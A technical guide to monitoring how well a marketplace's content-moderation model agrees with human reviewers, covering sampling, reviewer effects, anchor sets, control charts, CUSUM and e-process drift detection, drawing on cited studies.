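Many organisations already have human-reviewed cases from appeals and content reports, but these may not be a suitable sample.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to publish transparency reports that give the number of complaints about moderation decisions, the number of decisions reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. A reversal rate can differ greatly from an error rate, as it does for the marketplace.

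Assume again that the person's labels are correct. Each week the model removes 2,000 listings, 400 of them by mistake, and leaves up another 400 that violate the rules. Suppose that 30% of the sellers whose listings were wrongly removed appeal, along with 5% of those whose listings deserved removal. That makes 120 justified appeals and 80 unjustified ones. If the marketplace decides them all correctly, it can truthfully report that it reversed 60% of appealed removals, or 6% of all removals, even though 20% of all removals were mistakes.

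The reversal rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. If the rate is 60% and a simpler appeal form doubles the number of bad appeals, the rate drops to 43%.

None of the 400 violations that stayed up appears among the sellers' appeals, because sellers appeal only when a listing is removed. If the model became more lenient, wrongful removals and appeals would both fall while more prohibited goods went on sale, and if it removed nothing, there would be no reversals.

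User reports cover some of this gap, and the Digital Services Act also lets people complain if a platform leaves up something they reported. But people can only report problems they notice, and buyers are unlikely to report a counterfeit handbag they believe is real. Luo and Gao cite earlier evidence from a deployed system that explicit user feedback can be sparse and come mostly from a small subset of users. Appeals and reports are good for correcting individual mistakes and finding gaps in a rule, but they should be counted separately from the random sample.

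### How many cases

For a simple random sample of n cases, the 95% margin of error on an agreement rate p is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If reviewers and the model agree on 96% of 400 sampled listings, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Halving it takes 1,600 listings. The size of the marketplace hardly affects the margin, so a sample of 400 would be almost as precise if sellers posted two million listings a week.

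Estimates about violations need much larger samples. The weekly sample contains about 40 violations, so the margin on the model's 80% true-positive rate is about 12 points. A margin of 5 points would take roughly 250 violations, or 2,500 listings at 10% prevalence. The analyst could pool six weeks of samples to get about that many, but would then notice a change late.

*ES-Trace* (2026) shows how little a small sample can rule out. It uses a language-model judge to assess what the documentation of code-generating models discloses about ethical sourcing. Two people independently labelled 80 of the judge's cases without seeing its answers. They gave the same score 79% of the time, while the judge matched them 69% of the time. The difference in quadratic weighted kappa was −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.02. The paper correctly reports no statistically significant difference between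 the judge and the people, but the interval is also consistent with the judge being considerably worse. Across a stratified sample of 230 cases, weighted for its design, exact agreement was 76%.

These margins hold only if the cases are independent. If the software picks 40 sellers and takes 10 listings from each, one odd seller can produce ten disagreements. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of listings per seller and ρ is the correlation between disagreements within a seller. With ρ at 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 400 listings give about as much precision as 143 independent ones. Drawing listings individually is better.

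### How many reviewers per case

With a budget of 1,200 labels, the marketplace can have one person label each of 1,200 listings or three people label each of 400. Using one person per listing gives a more precise agreement rate, while using three gives a better reference label and shows how often people disagree. A team can also collect one label for most cases and three for a fixed random share.

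The team should keep the number of reviewers per listing constant. Suppose that reviewers err on 5% of listings and the model errs on 2%, and that they all make their errors independently. The model would agree with a single reviewer on 93% of listings and with the majority of three reviewers on 97%. Switching from one reviewer to three would therefore look like an improvement in the model, even though the model had not changed.

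Majorities help only when individual reviewers are right more often than wrong. If each of three reviewers has an independent chance p of catching a violation, the majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. That can happen when violations are rare, because people who seldom see a positive case become readier to answer "no". Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majorities of seven missed even more.

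The marketplace's violation rate is also 10%. Its reviewers should do better than students doing an unfamiliar medical task, but the same effect has appeared in radiology and airport baggage screening.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical data. A third of the images were test images, and people learned the right answer after each one. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the researchers increased the share of test images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. So enriching a queue with violations may change how reviewers judge everything in it. Reweighting can't undo that, which is a reason to keep the mix of the queue steady even if it isn't representative.

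Asking reviewers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers gave Epping and colleagues another way to reduce misses. They adjusted each person's stated probabilities, averaged nine of them per image, and adjusted the average again, using the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β.

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. The values of α and β come from the test images. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, the group's miss rate was about 9%, compared with 28% for ordinary votes, and its false-alarm rate was about 3%. Without the second adjustment, the group missed more than half of the cancerous cells.

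### Blind and assisted review

A screen that shows the model's answer and asks the reviewer to confirm it is quicker to build, but it encourages automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions can change the labels people choose. They hired 410 crowdworkers to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people on each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the majority labels of the unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. For Llama, a model from Meta, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 of 200 excerpts without suggestions to 19 with them. The workers who saw suggestions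 weren't any faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

Some of the increase may come from suggestions helping people, since a suggestion can remind them of a theme they overlooked. The experiment had no independent correct answers, so it can't show how much was help and how much was deference. The task was also subjective, and specialists might be less swayed by suggestions. Either explanation is a problem for monitoring, because the labels are no longer an independent check on the model.

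Schroeder and colleagues point out that agreement between reviewers also rises when everyone sees the same suggestion, so it is no safeguard here. Suggestions from people seem to cause a similar problem. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had validators check the work of earlier annotators. The validators agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other, so Pastor and Oostdijk left the validators out of the agreement figures.

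Assisted review may still produce better decisions. When Luo and Gao's team compared workflows on one chatbot, the model judge alone was right about task completion 75.6% of the time, the human alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%, though the team reported no confidence intervals for the comparison. A sensible arrangement is to collect and save a blind label before showing the model's answer to whoever makes the final decision. The analyst should compute agreement from the blind labels, because the model's answer influences the final ones.

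Keeping reviewers blind to the model's answer takes some care. A "removed" banner reveals it, and the order of the queue may too. Reviewers who know that a listing came from the low-confidence group also know something about its score.

### Reviewers who consult a language model

Hiding the model's answer achieves little if reviewers paste the case into a chatbot. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use* reports field experiments on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. In the first, 161 workers summarised scientific abstracts, and a classifier estimated which summaries came from a language model. Asking workers not to use a language model, or making one harder to use, reduced the practice, but it remained common. The temptation may be weaker in a review queue, because clicking "keep" takes less effort than writing a summary.

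Chatbot use is harder to detect in labels than in summaries because labels have no prose style to examine. Two reviewers who copy the same chatbot will agree with each other almost perfectly, so any check that rewards agreement will rank them above honest colleagues. If the marketplace's own model resembles the chatbot, it will also agree with these reviewers more often.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much reviewers still agree once the chatbot's answer is known. The team gets its own label for each case from a popular language model and groups the cases by that label. Within each group, it calculates how often two reviewers agree on the same case and subtracts how often their labels match on two different cases. The score is the average of these differences over the groups.

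Two honest reviewers checking 360 listings that the chatbot would keep might each remove 12, including 8 that both remove. They agree on 352 listings, or 97.8%. One reviewer's label on a listing would match the other's label on a different listing 93.6% of the time, so their score in this group is the difference, 4.2 points. Two reviewers who copy the chatbot keep all 360. Their labels match 100% of the time, whether they are compared on the same listing or on different ones, so they score zero. This score is the numerator of kappa, calculated separately for each answer that the chatbot gives.

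Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated cheaters, using two sets of subjective labels and five language models. It worked best against people who copy some answers or click at random. People who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's are harder to catch, and catching them may take many cases with verified answers. The method also requires that the team's model be similar to the one the cheaters use, and that reviewers know something the chatbot doesn't. If the chatbot is as good as they are, honest reviewers will also score close to zero.

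### Which reviewers

Pastor and Oostdijk's corpus shows how much agreement can depend on who is on the team. They asked five annotators to find enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, in 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19. The plan was for everyone to label everything, but the work was exhausting. Most annotators found more than two hours a day excruciating, and several had to cut back. Different trios therefore labelled different batches, all under the same guidelines:

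| Annotators | Krippendorff's alpha in each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.32 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.28, 0.22 |

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the spread mainly to the composition of the teams. The table alone isn't enough to show this, since alpha varied by 0.22 among batches that the same three people labelled. Better evidence comes from a reference set of 186 tweets that all five annotators labelled. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 agreed strongly with one another on this set, with pairwise kappa as high as 0.80, while annotators 4 and 5 agreed less with everyone.

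A change in who reviews the cases can look like a change in the model. Suppose one marketplace reviewer agrees with the model on 98% of listings and another on 92%. If the first labels two thirds of the sample, overall agreement is 96%. If they swap shares because of a holiday, it drops to 94%. The analyst can correct for this by treating reviewers as strata and keeping their weights at two thirds and one third. This only works if the software assigns listings to reviewers at random, so that neither gets harder ones. A new reviewer has no history to compare with, so it helps to have new and established reviewers label some of the same cases for a few weeks.

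Test results also depend on the mix of opinions on the review team. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group that disagreed about the correct labels. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their replacement test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. If recruitment changes which group is larger, the same model could go from passing to failing.

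Crowdworkers may be a poor substitute for trained reviewers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, on both easier and harder tasks. Crowdworkers consistently agreed with the coders less.

Even a steady reviewer sometimes judges the same case differently the second time. The crowdworkers who relabelled disputed texts for Abercrombie and colleagues contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. Even the most consistent of the 16 did so on 18.5% of texts, so the problem wasn't limited to a few careless people. Few teams know the rate for their own reviewers. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves.

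The marketplace could measure how often reviewers slip by giving them a few listings each week that they have already labeled. If they match their earlier labels 97% of the time, and their slips are random, they slip on about 1.5% of listings. That would account for about 6 of the 16 weekly disagreements with the model. The interval between the two reviews has to be long enough for reviewers to forget their first answer. It should also stay the same, because two earlier studies found that consistency keeps falling as the interval grows.

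Abercrombie and colleagues suggest reading the two kinds of consistency together. Reviewers who disagree with each other but not with themselves probably have different standards, whereas reviewers who also disagree with themselves may be facing ambiguous cases or not paying attention. This is plausible, but their own check didn't confirm it. Two experts tried to sort the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but they often disagreed, and their categories didn't predict either kind of consistency.

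### The anchor set

The marketplace's anchor set is the fixed group of cases that shows whether the model itself has changed. It might contain 300 listings, half of them violations, from all the main product categories. A good share should be close calls, because a slight change to the model will affect those decisions first, while almost any version would remove an obvious weapon. The agreement rate on this set will be well below the weekly 96%, and the analyst should compare it only with earlier results on the same set. Several reviewers should label every case blind, with an expert settling disagreements. If a label is wrong, the set can still show that the model has changed, but an improvement on that case will look like a mistake.

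Freezing a case means saving the text, photographs and seller details exactly as the model received them, along with the version of the rule that applied. If experts later correct a label or the rule changes, the team should save a new version of the set and recalculate the model's earlier scores against it. Luo and Gao likewise recommend versioning reference labels and auditing them again.

Engineers must not train the model on anchor cases, use them as examples in its prompt or tune it until it gets them right. Otherwise its score on the anchor set can rise while its performance on live listings stays the same or gets worse. Even choosing between releases by their anchor scores gradually fits the model to the set, so separate cases are safer for that choice.

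Any fixed set also goes out of date as sellers move to new products. The team can replace a quarter of it at a time, scoring the outgoing and incoming cases with the same model version on the same day. If the model agrees with 84% of the labels on the outgoing cases and 80% of those on the incoming cases, the incoming cases are harder by 4 points, and the analyst can allow for that difference when continuing the series.

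Unlike the anchor cases, test cases slipped into reviewers' queues check whether a person is labelling correctly now. They have to look like ordinary work, and they need to be replaced often because people remember listings and tell each other about them. A model doesn't benefit from having scored the anchor cases before, as long as it hasn't trained on them. Luo and Gao's team uses a static expert-labelled set to test new versions of the judge and a regularly renewed set to test reviewers. Tests every two weeks led the team to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. Test cases can also help expose reviewers who collude, if the reviewers can't tell which cases are tests.

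## Deciding when a fall in agreement is real

Suppose the marketplace's kappa is 0.78 one week and 0.70 the next. In a sample of 400 listings, that means disagreements rose from 16 to 21 or 22. If the true disagreement rate is still 4%, chance alone will produce 22 or more disagreements in about 8% of weeks. The new kappa is also well inside the 95% interval around the old one. Drops of at least 0.08 between consecutive weeks are even more common, occurring about one week in seven, because both weeks' figures contain sampling error.

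### Testing every week

An analyst might run a significance test each week and investigate whenever the result passes the 5% level, which here takes about 23 disagreements. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%,

and the average is 2.6. More frequent checks make this worse, as when rolling tests in Li's experiments gave false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. An analyst who keeps looking until the figures seem bad hasn't chosen one.

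One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests. This raises the alarm level to 30 disagreements and keeps the chance of a false alarm during the year below 5%. But it tests each week separately, so six weeks in a row with 24 disagreements would never raise an alarm. That run would be strong evidence of a change, since a normal week has that many disagreements only 3% of the time.

### Control charts

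Factories have used control charts since the early twentieth century to decide when a process needs attention. For a proportion p measured on samples of n cases, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits as

p ± 3√(p(1 − p) / n).

With a 4% disagreement rate and 400 listings, the limits are about 1.1% and 6.9%, so 28 or more disagreements, or 4 or fewer, would trigger an alarm. The lower limit is worth keeping because disagreement would fall if reviewers copied the model.

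If nothing changes, a week with 28 or more disagreements occurs about once every six years. If the disagreement rate rises to 7%, just over half of weeks have at least 28, so the alarm comes after two weeks on average. A rise to 5% takes 21 weeks to detect on average, and by then the marketplace has had over 4,000 extra disagreements.

These figures depend on knowing the normal rate. Suppose the analyst estimated 4% from a single week's sample, but the true rate was 5% all along. The chart would then raise a false alarm every 21 weeks. Using eight normal weeks, with 3,200 listings, would narrow the margin of error on that estimate to 0.7 percentage points.

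The formula also assumes the true rate is the same in every normal week. If it were 3% in half the weeks and 5% in the other half, the average would still be 4%, but false alarms would come about every 42 weeks. An analyst can check for such variation by comparing the standard deviation of the baseline weeks' counts with the 3.9 expected from chance alone.

### Cumulative sums

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up small excesses from one week to the next. Let X_t be the number of disagreements in week t. The analyst calculates

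S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + X_t − k),

starting from zero, and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit. The reference value k lies between the normal count and the count that the analyst wants to detect. To detect a rise from p₀ to p₁, it is

k = n × ln[(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)] / ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))].

For a rise from 4% to 7%, k is about 21.5. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a simpler rule for measurements on a standardised scale, which sets k at half the shift. The equivalent here is the midpoint between 16 and 28 disagreements (4% and 7% of 400), which is 22, so the two rules give nearly the same value.

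The analyst sets the limit by simulating many years of weekly disagreement counts at a steady 4% rate and counting the false alarms each candidate limit gives. A limit of 7 gives roughly one false alarm every seven years. Suppose five weeks then have 15, 24, 19, 25 and 26 disagreements. The sum goes 0, 2.5, 0, 3.5, 8, and the fifth week triggers an alarm although no single week reached 28.

The sum also gives a rough date for the change. Emura and Ho (2016) describe Page's estimate, which is the last time the sum was zero. Here that is the third week, so the analyst would first look at what happened between the third and fourth weeks. They also describe a maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses the data more fully and is usually said to be more precise. However, they interpret the published simulations as showing that Page's estimate can be better when the chart is tuned to the right size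 of change.

Tuning matters for detection too. A CUSUM for a rise to 5% has a k of about 17.9 and needs a limit of about 17. All the figures below are approximate averages:

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay after a rise to 5% | Delay after a rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, alarm at 28 | 6 years | 21 weeks | 2 weeks |
| CUSUM tuned to 7% | 7 years | 15 weeks | 2 weeks |
| CUSUM tuned to 5% | 6 years | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |

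The last rule looks best here only if the marketplace cares about a one-point rise. A team that wouldn't act on 5% should tune its CUSUM to a larger change, or it will spend time investigating alarms it doesn't want.

A CUSUM that adds a point after each case can raise an alarm before the end of the week. *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* compares this kind with one that adds a point after each sample. However, the per-case CUSUM assumes that cases are independent, and *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* (2008) found that neither it nor the ordinary control chart is robust when neighbouring cases are correlated. Shuffling the sample before review keeps one seller's listings from arriving together.

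### E-processes

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against "nothing has changed", and an analyst can check it after every case without inflating the false-alarm rate. One way to understand it is as a series of bets. The analyst starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by 1.96 whenever the reviewer and the model disagree on a listing, and by 0.96 whenever they agree. At a disagreement rate of 4%, the expected multiplier is

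0.04 × 1.96 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 1,

so the bet is fair and on average the value doesn't grow. A result called Ville's inequality says that a fair bet of this kind has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the marketplace runs the process and however often the analyst looks. *CELEUS* (2026) relies on the same property to evaluate language models with as few human judgments as possible.

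If the disagreement rate doubles to 8%, the logarithm of the value grows on average by

0.08 × ln 1.96 + 0.92 × ln 0.96 = 0.0163

per listing. Reaching 20 takes ln 20 / 0.0163, or roughly 184 listings, which is less than half of one week's sample.

The multipliers come from the formula 1 + λ(x − 0.04), where x is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and λ is the size of the bet. A bet of λ = 1 is close to ideal for detecting a doubling of the disagreement rate but poor for detecting small changes. With this bet, the losses on agreements outweigh the gains on disagreements when the rate is below about 5.7%. If the rate rose to 5%, the value would tend to shrink and the alarm might never go off. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave an e-process powerless to detect a real change.

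A smaller bet of λ = 0.25 would detect the rise to 5%, but only after about 2,500 listings, or six weeks of samples. The analyst can run both bets and average their values, because an average of fair bets is also fair. Either bet can then trigger the alarm on its own by reaching 40. Detecting a doubling would take about 227 listings instead of 184, which seems acceptable.

A more serious problem is that the larger bet loses value while nothing is wrong. After a normal week with 16 disagreements and 384 agreements, its value falls from 1 to about 0.007. After ten such weeks, it is so low that a doubling of the disagreement rate would take about eight weeks to trigger an alarm.

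*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new e-process at every case and combining them. In the simplest version, the analyst raises the value to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1, then applies the next multiplier. This is a CUSUM in multiplicative form. The analyst can set its limit without simulation, because an alarm at A guarantees an average of at least A cases before a false alarm. An alarm at 20 would now be too low, since it guarantees an average of only 20 listings. To guarantee an average of at least a year, or 20,800 listings, the alarm has to be at 20,800. Detecting a doubling then takes about 610 listings, or a week and a half.

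A guarantee about the average may be weaker than it sounds. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives a counterexample that amounts to a monitor that raises an alarm on the first case 99% of the time and otherwise runs for 100 times the required length. That monitor still has the required average. The restarted e-process also meets a stricter condition, which is that the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. To keep that chance below 5% for a year, the marketplace would set the alarm threshold A at 416,000. A doubling would then take about 795 listings to detect, which adds about half a week of delay.

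The choice of detector depends mainly on how the labels arrive. A team that gets a fixed batch each week and has a good record of normal weeks will probably find a CUSUM easiest to run and explain. An e-process suits a team whose labels arrive irregularly, or one that wants a false-alarm guarantee without running simulations.

### What to monitor instead of kappa

None of these methods works well on kappa itself. CUSUMs and e-processes are built from contributions whose expected value is known when nothing has changed, and a single listing doesn't have a kappa. The analyst could chart one kappa per week, but its normal value and its noise would both change with prevalence. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends reporting percent agreement and confidence intervals alongside kappa. A monthly report can still include kappa with those figures, while the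 alarm uses a simpler measure.

The disagreement rate is the obvious replacement and is good enough for a first monitor, but it mixes two kinds of error. Suppose the model starts to miss twice as many violations. Listings that only the person removes rise from 8 to 16 a week, while those that only the model removes stay at 8, so the overall rate rises from 4% to 6%. The e-process with λ = 1 would need about 1,500 listings to detect that increase.

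Looking only at the listings that the reviewer removes is much faster. The model normally keeps 20% of these, but keeps 40% after the change. A fair bet for this stream multiplies the value by 2 when the model keeps such a listing and by 0.75 when it removes it. On average, the value reaches 20 after about 29 reviewer removals, which takes about 290 sampled listings. The analyst would run a second monitor on the listings that reviewers keep, of which the model normally removes 2.2%.

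Separate monitors also work better when prevalence changes. If violations fall from 10% of listings to 2% and the model then misses twice the share of them, the overall disagreement rate falls from 4% to 3%, so a monitor set to detect a rise would not raise an alert. The monitor on reviewer removals would still detect the problem, but it would take almost four weeks because each sample would contain only about eight removals.

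*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a similar idea to monitor models of loan risk. Its monitor conditions on each month's count, so a change in the overall level cannot trigger it. In the marketplace, conditioning on the reviewer's label has much the same effect, as long as the reviewers haven't changed.

### Separate monitors for separate groups

A problem confined to one kind of case can go unnoticed in the overall disagreement rate. Suppose the marketplace has ten product categories of equal size, and disagreement rises from 4% to 12% in one of them but stays at 4% in the rest. The overall rate rises only to 4.8%, which is too small an increase for the e-process with λ = 1 to detect.

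Li tested this on scores for chatbot answers. The simulated fault lowered quality on one scoring criterion in one topic, and a cheap model judge couldn't detect it. A more expensive judge checked 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the milder version of the fault at any of those rates. Separate monitors for each combination of topic and criterion detected it, though not in every run.

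Using more monitors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten categories has its own 5% risk, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm could be as high as 40%. Li uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of monitors. For the marketplace's ten categories, the alarm level for each e-process would rise from 20 to 200.

The higher alarm level slows detection, but the smaller samples slow it more. Each category contributes only about 40 listings a week. If disagreement in one category triples, its e-process needs about 118 listings, or three weeks, to raise an alarm, compared with 67 listings at an alarm level of 20. If disagreement only doubles, it needs 325 listings, or eight weeks. A team that divides its cases into fifty small groups may end up with monitors that almost never raise an alarm in time.

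The ordinary control chart also works poorly for small groups. With 40 listings, the chart's upper limit is 5.3 disagreements, so it raises an alarm at 6. Counts this small are skewed, and a normal category reaches 6 in about 0.5% of weeks. With ten categories, this produces a false alarm every 21 weeks on average. SAS's *NPCHART Statement* describes setting limits from the probabilities themselves instead of using the usual three standard deviations.

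It seems best to keep the overall monitor and add a few more for the groups where a failure would do the most harm or is most likely to start. New products and new sellers would be natural choices for the marketplace.

### Netflix's moving threshold

Each week, Netflix resets the standard its judge must meet, using the scores of people who rated the same 300 or so explanations. At least three people rate each explanation. Kong and colleagues describe a sample that favours newer titles and contains fixed proportions of explanations that the judge passed immediately, passed after revision or rejected.

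The team scores the judge and each rater against the majority label on three measures. They are the share of bad explanations rejected, the share of good ones passed, and the share of bad ones rejected for the right reason. For each measure M, the judge must satisfy

M(judge) ≥ mean of M(raters) − 2 × standard deviation of M(raters).

If the judge falls below this level on any measure, the system raises an alert. The team applies the rule to the whole sample and again to newly added titles. An alert triggers automatic retuning of the judge's instructions, but a person must approve the new version before it goes live.

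No alert fired during the five-week online test, but the weekly reviews kept finding faults that the measures missed. In some borderline cases, the right label depended on how confidently the explanation was worded. Two stand-up specials could share the same tags but come from very different cultural contexts. Some explanations met every required criterion but were still confusing. Kong and colleagues respond to recurring problems like these by revising the guidelines and retuning the judge. Over those five weeks, the reviews were more useful than the alerts, which have not yet caught a real fault.

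Kong and colleagues deliberately chose a moving threshold. A harder sample makes the raters disagree more, which widens the band, so the judge isn't flagged for cases that people also find hard. But careless raters widen the band too. Suppose three raters correctly reject 94%, 92% and 90% of the bad explanations. Their mean is 92% and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the judge has to reach 88%. If the third rater gets careless and drops to 70%, the mean falls to 85%, the standard deviation rises to 13 points, and the judge has to reach only 59%. It could then miss four in ten bad explanations without triggering an alert, while the human check is also weaker.

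Three raters are also too few to estimate the spread reliably. If the true standard deviation is 2 points, the estimate can easily be anywhere between 0.3 and 3.8 points. A judge as good as the raters would fall below the threshold about 11% of the time, assuming independent and normally distributed scores. Three measures on two samples make six comparisons a week, so such a judge would trigger several false alerts in five weeks. There were none, which suggests that Netflix's judge scored better than a typical rater, that the bands were wide, or that Netflix estimated them from more than three raters.

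A team could keep the advantage of the moving threshold and avoid most of its weakness by taking the standard deviation from a long baseline period and updating it rarely. It could then track the raters' spread on a control chart, so that a sudden increase would prompt someone to check the raters and the sample instead of lowering the standard for the judge.

### Monitoring with few labels

In related work, statisticians track the risk of a deployed model, which usually means its average error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas say in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) that a monitor should ignore harmless changes in the cases, raise an alarm when errors increase by more than a chosen tolerance, and allow continuous checking without more false alarms. Their method needs true labels, which are expensive, and compares a lower bound on the model's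 error rate since launch with an upper bound on its original error rate.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small number of human labels by adding labels from another model. In the simplest form, the estimate is

error rate on model-labelled cases + (error rate by human labels − error rate by model labels, both on the human-labelled cases).

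Suppose a second model labels 6,000 of the marketplace's listings and disagrees with the deployed model on 6% of them. On the 400 listings that people also labelled, the deployed model's disagreement rate is 5.5% with the second model and 4% with the people. The second model therefore overstates the error rate by about 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 4.5%. This correction removes the second model's bias even if that model is inaccurate, but an inaccurate model adds little precision to the estimate.

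Adding model labels to human labels sped up detection modestly in the experiments. In a test on a question-answering model, each time step had 1 human label and 15 model labels. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using human labels alone. Better labelling models helped more, with the average alarm coming at step 450 for GPT-4.1 and step 509 for a small open model. The limit on false alarms was fairly loose, allowing an overall 25% chance of one.

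Both methods track the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If the marketplace's error rate were 4% for 50 weeks and then jumped to 8%, the running average would take another 17 weeks to pass 5%, even without allowing for sampling error. A restarted e-process would detect the jump much sooner. Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for persistent degradation, for which a running average makes more sense.

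Cao asks when to spend the labels. A team that labels one case in 100 may have to wait 99 cases after a change before it gets any new evidence. For monitors that choose when to label using only earlier labels, Cao proves that when labels are rare, the worst-case delay is at least about

ln A / h + 1/b,

where A sets the false-alarm control, h is the evidence from each labelled case, and b is the share of cases labelled in normal times. The first term is the delay if the team labelled every case after the change, and the second is the wait for the first label. The marketplace labels 2% of listings, so its wait is only 50 listings. The wait matters in systems that label very few cases but can quickly label many more when something looks wrong.

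A monitor can check every case's inputs without labels, so it can request more labels when the inputs start to look different. Cao tested this with models trained on Californian census data to predict income and commuting time, then applied to people in other states. In normal conditions, the monitors requested labels for 1%, 0.5% or 0.2% of cases. When a harmful change also altered the inputs, the best monitor that ignored the inputs took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm as the monitor that used them. The gap was widest when the fewest cases were labelled.

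The method fails when the inputs look the same and only the correct answers have changed, such as when a marketplace changes its rule. On the commuting task with 0.2% of cases labelled, it missed the change in all 500 runs, each 200,000 cases long. A monitor that used only past labels missed it in 2 runs, and a hybrid of the two missed it in 49.

Harmless changes caused the opposite problem, which was too many label requests. The income model made fewer errors in Washington, DC, than in California (14.9% against 17.1%), but the data on people there differed enough that the monitor requested more than 99% of the labels. For the marketplace, a burst of Christmas listings might use up the month's review budget even if the model made no more mistakes than usual. A cap on extra labels would prevent that, but it would also delay the alarm when a change is harmful.

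## Finding out what drifted

When the marketplace's agreement rate falls from 96% to 93% and stays there, the cause could be a change in the listings, the model, the reviewers or the rule. The analyst can narrow this down by comparing the reviewers' answers with the model's on both new listings and the anchor set. New listings reflect current conditions, but their correct labels are uncertain. The anchor set's cases and labels are fixed, so if answers on it change, the labellers must have changed.

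### Four comparisons

On new listings, the analyst can compare two reviewers with each other and a reviewer with the model. On the anchor set, the analyst can compare the frozen labels with the model's current answers and with the reviewers'. Reviewers receive the anchors as test cases mixed into their ordinary queue.

Each cause tends to affect these four readings differently:

| What changed | Reviewer with reviewer, new cases | Reviewer with model, new cases | Model on anchors | Reviewers on anchors |
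|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cases got harder | Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| New cases exposed a weakness in the model | Steady | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| The model itself changed | Steady | Usually falls | Changes | Steady |
| One reviewer drifted | Falls | Falls | Steady | Falls for that reviewer |
| All reviewers drifted the same way | Steady | Falls | Steady | Falls |
| Reviewers follow a new rule, the model doesn't | Steady | Falls | Steady | Falls |
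| Reviewers and model both follow a new rule | Steady | Steady | Falls | Falls |

When all the reviewers drift in the same way, they agree with each other but disagree with the model and the old labels. The same pattern appears when only the reviewers are following a new rule. Checking the records usually shows which has happened, because a rule change has a date and a text. If the marketplace banned a type of knife in March, and reviewers now disagree with the anchor labels only on knives, the new rule probably explains the disagreement. If there is no record of a rule change, an expert who hasn't been working in the queue can relabel the disputed anchors from the written rule.

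Harder cases and one drifting reviewer both lower agreement on new listings, so the analyst needs the reviewers' anchor labels to tell them apart. If a model update affects only products missing from the anchor set, the model will appear to be weak on new cases.

The four readings also differ in precision. Suppose two people label 100 of the 400 sampled listings and normally agree on 95% of them. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so one week of data isn't enough to distinguish 95% from 91%.

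The model's result on the anchors is much more precise, because it labels the same 300 listings every time. Suppose it matches 252 of the frozen labels (84%) before an update and 237 (79%) after it. If these results came from two separate samples, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. But with the same listings, the analyst can see which answers changed. If 21 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the evidence of a change in accuracy is stronger, because an update that didn't affect accuracy would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.6% of the time.

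Some language models give different answers when they score the same case twice. Re-scoring the anchors twice in a normal week shows how many answers change by chance.

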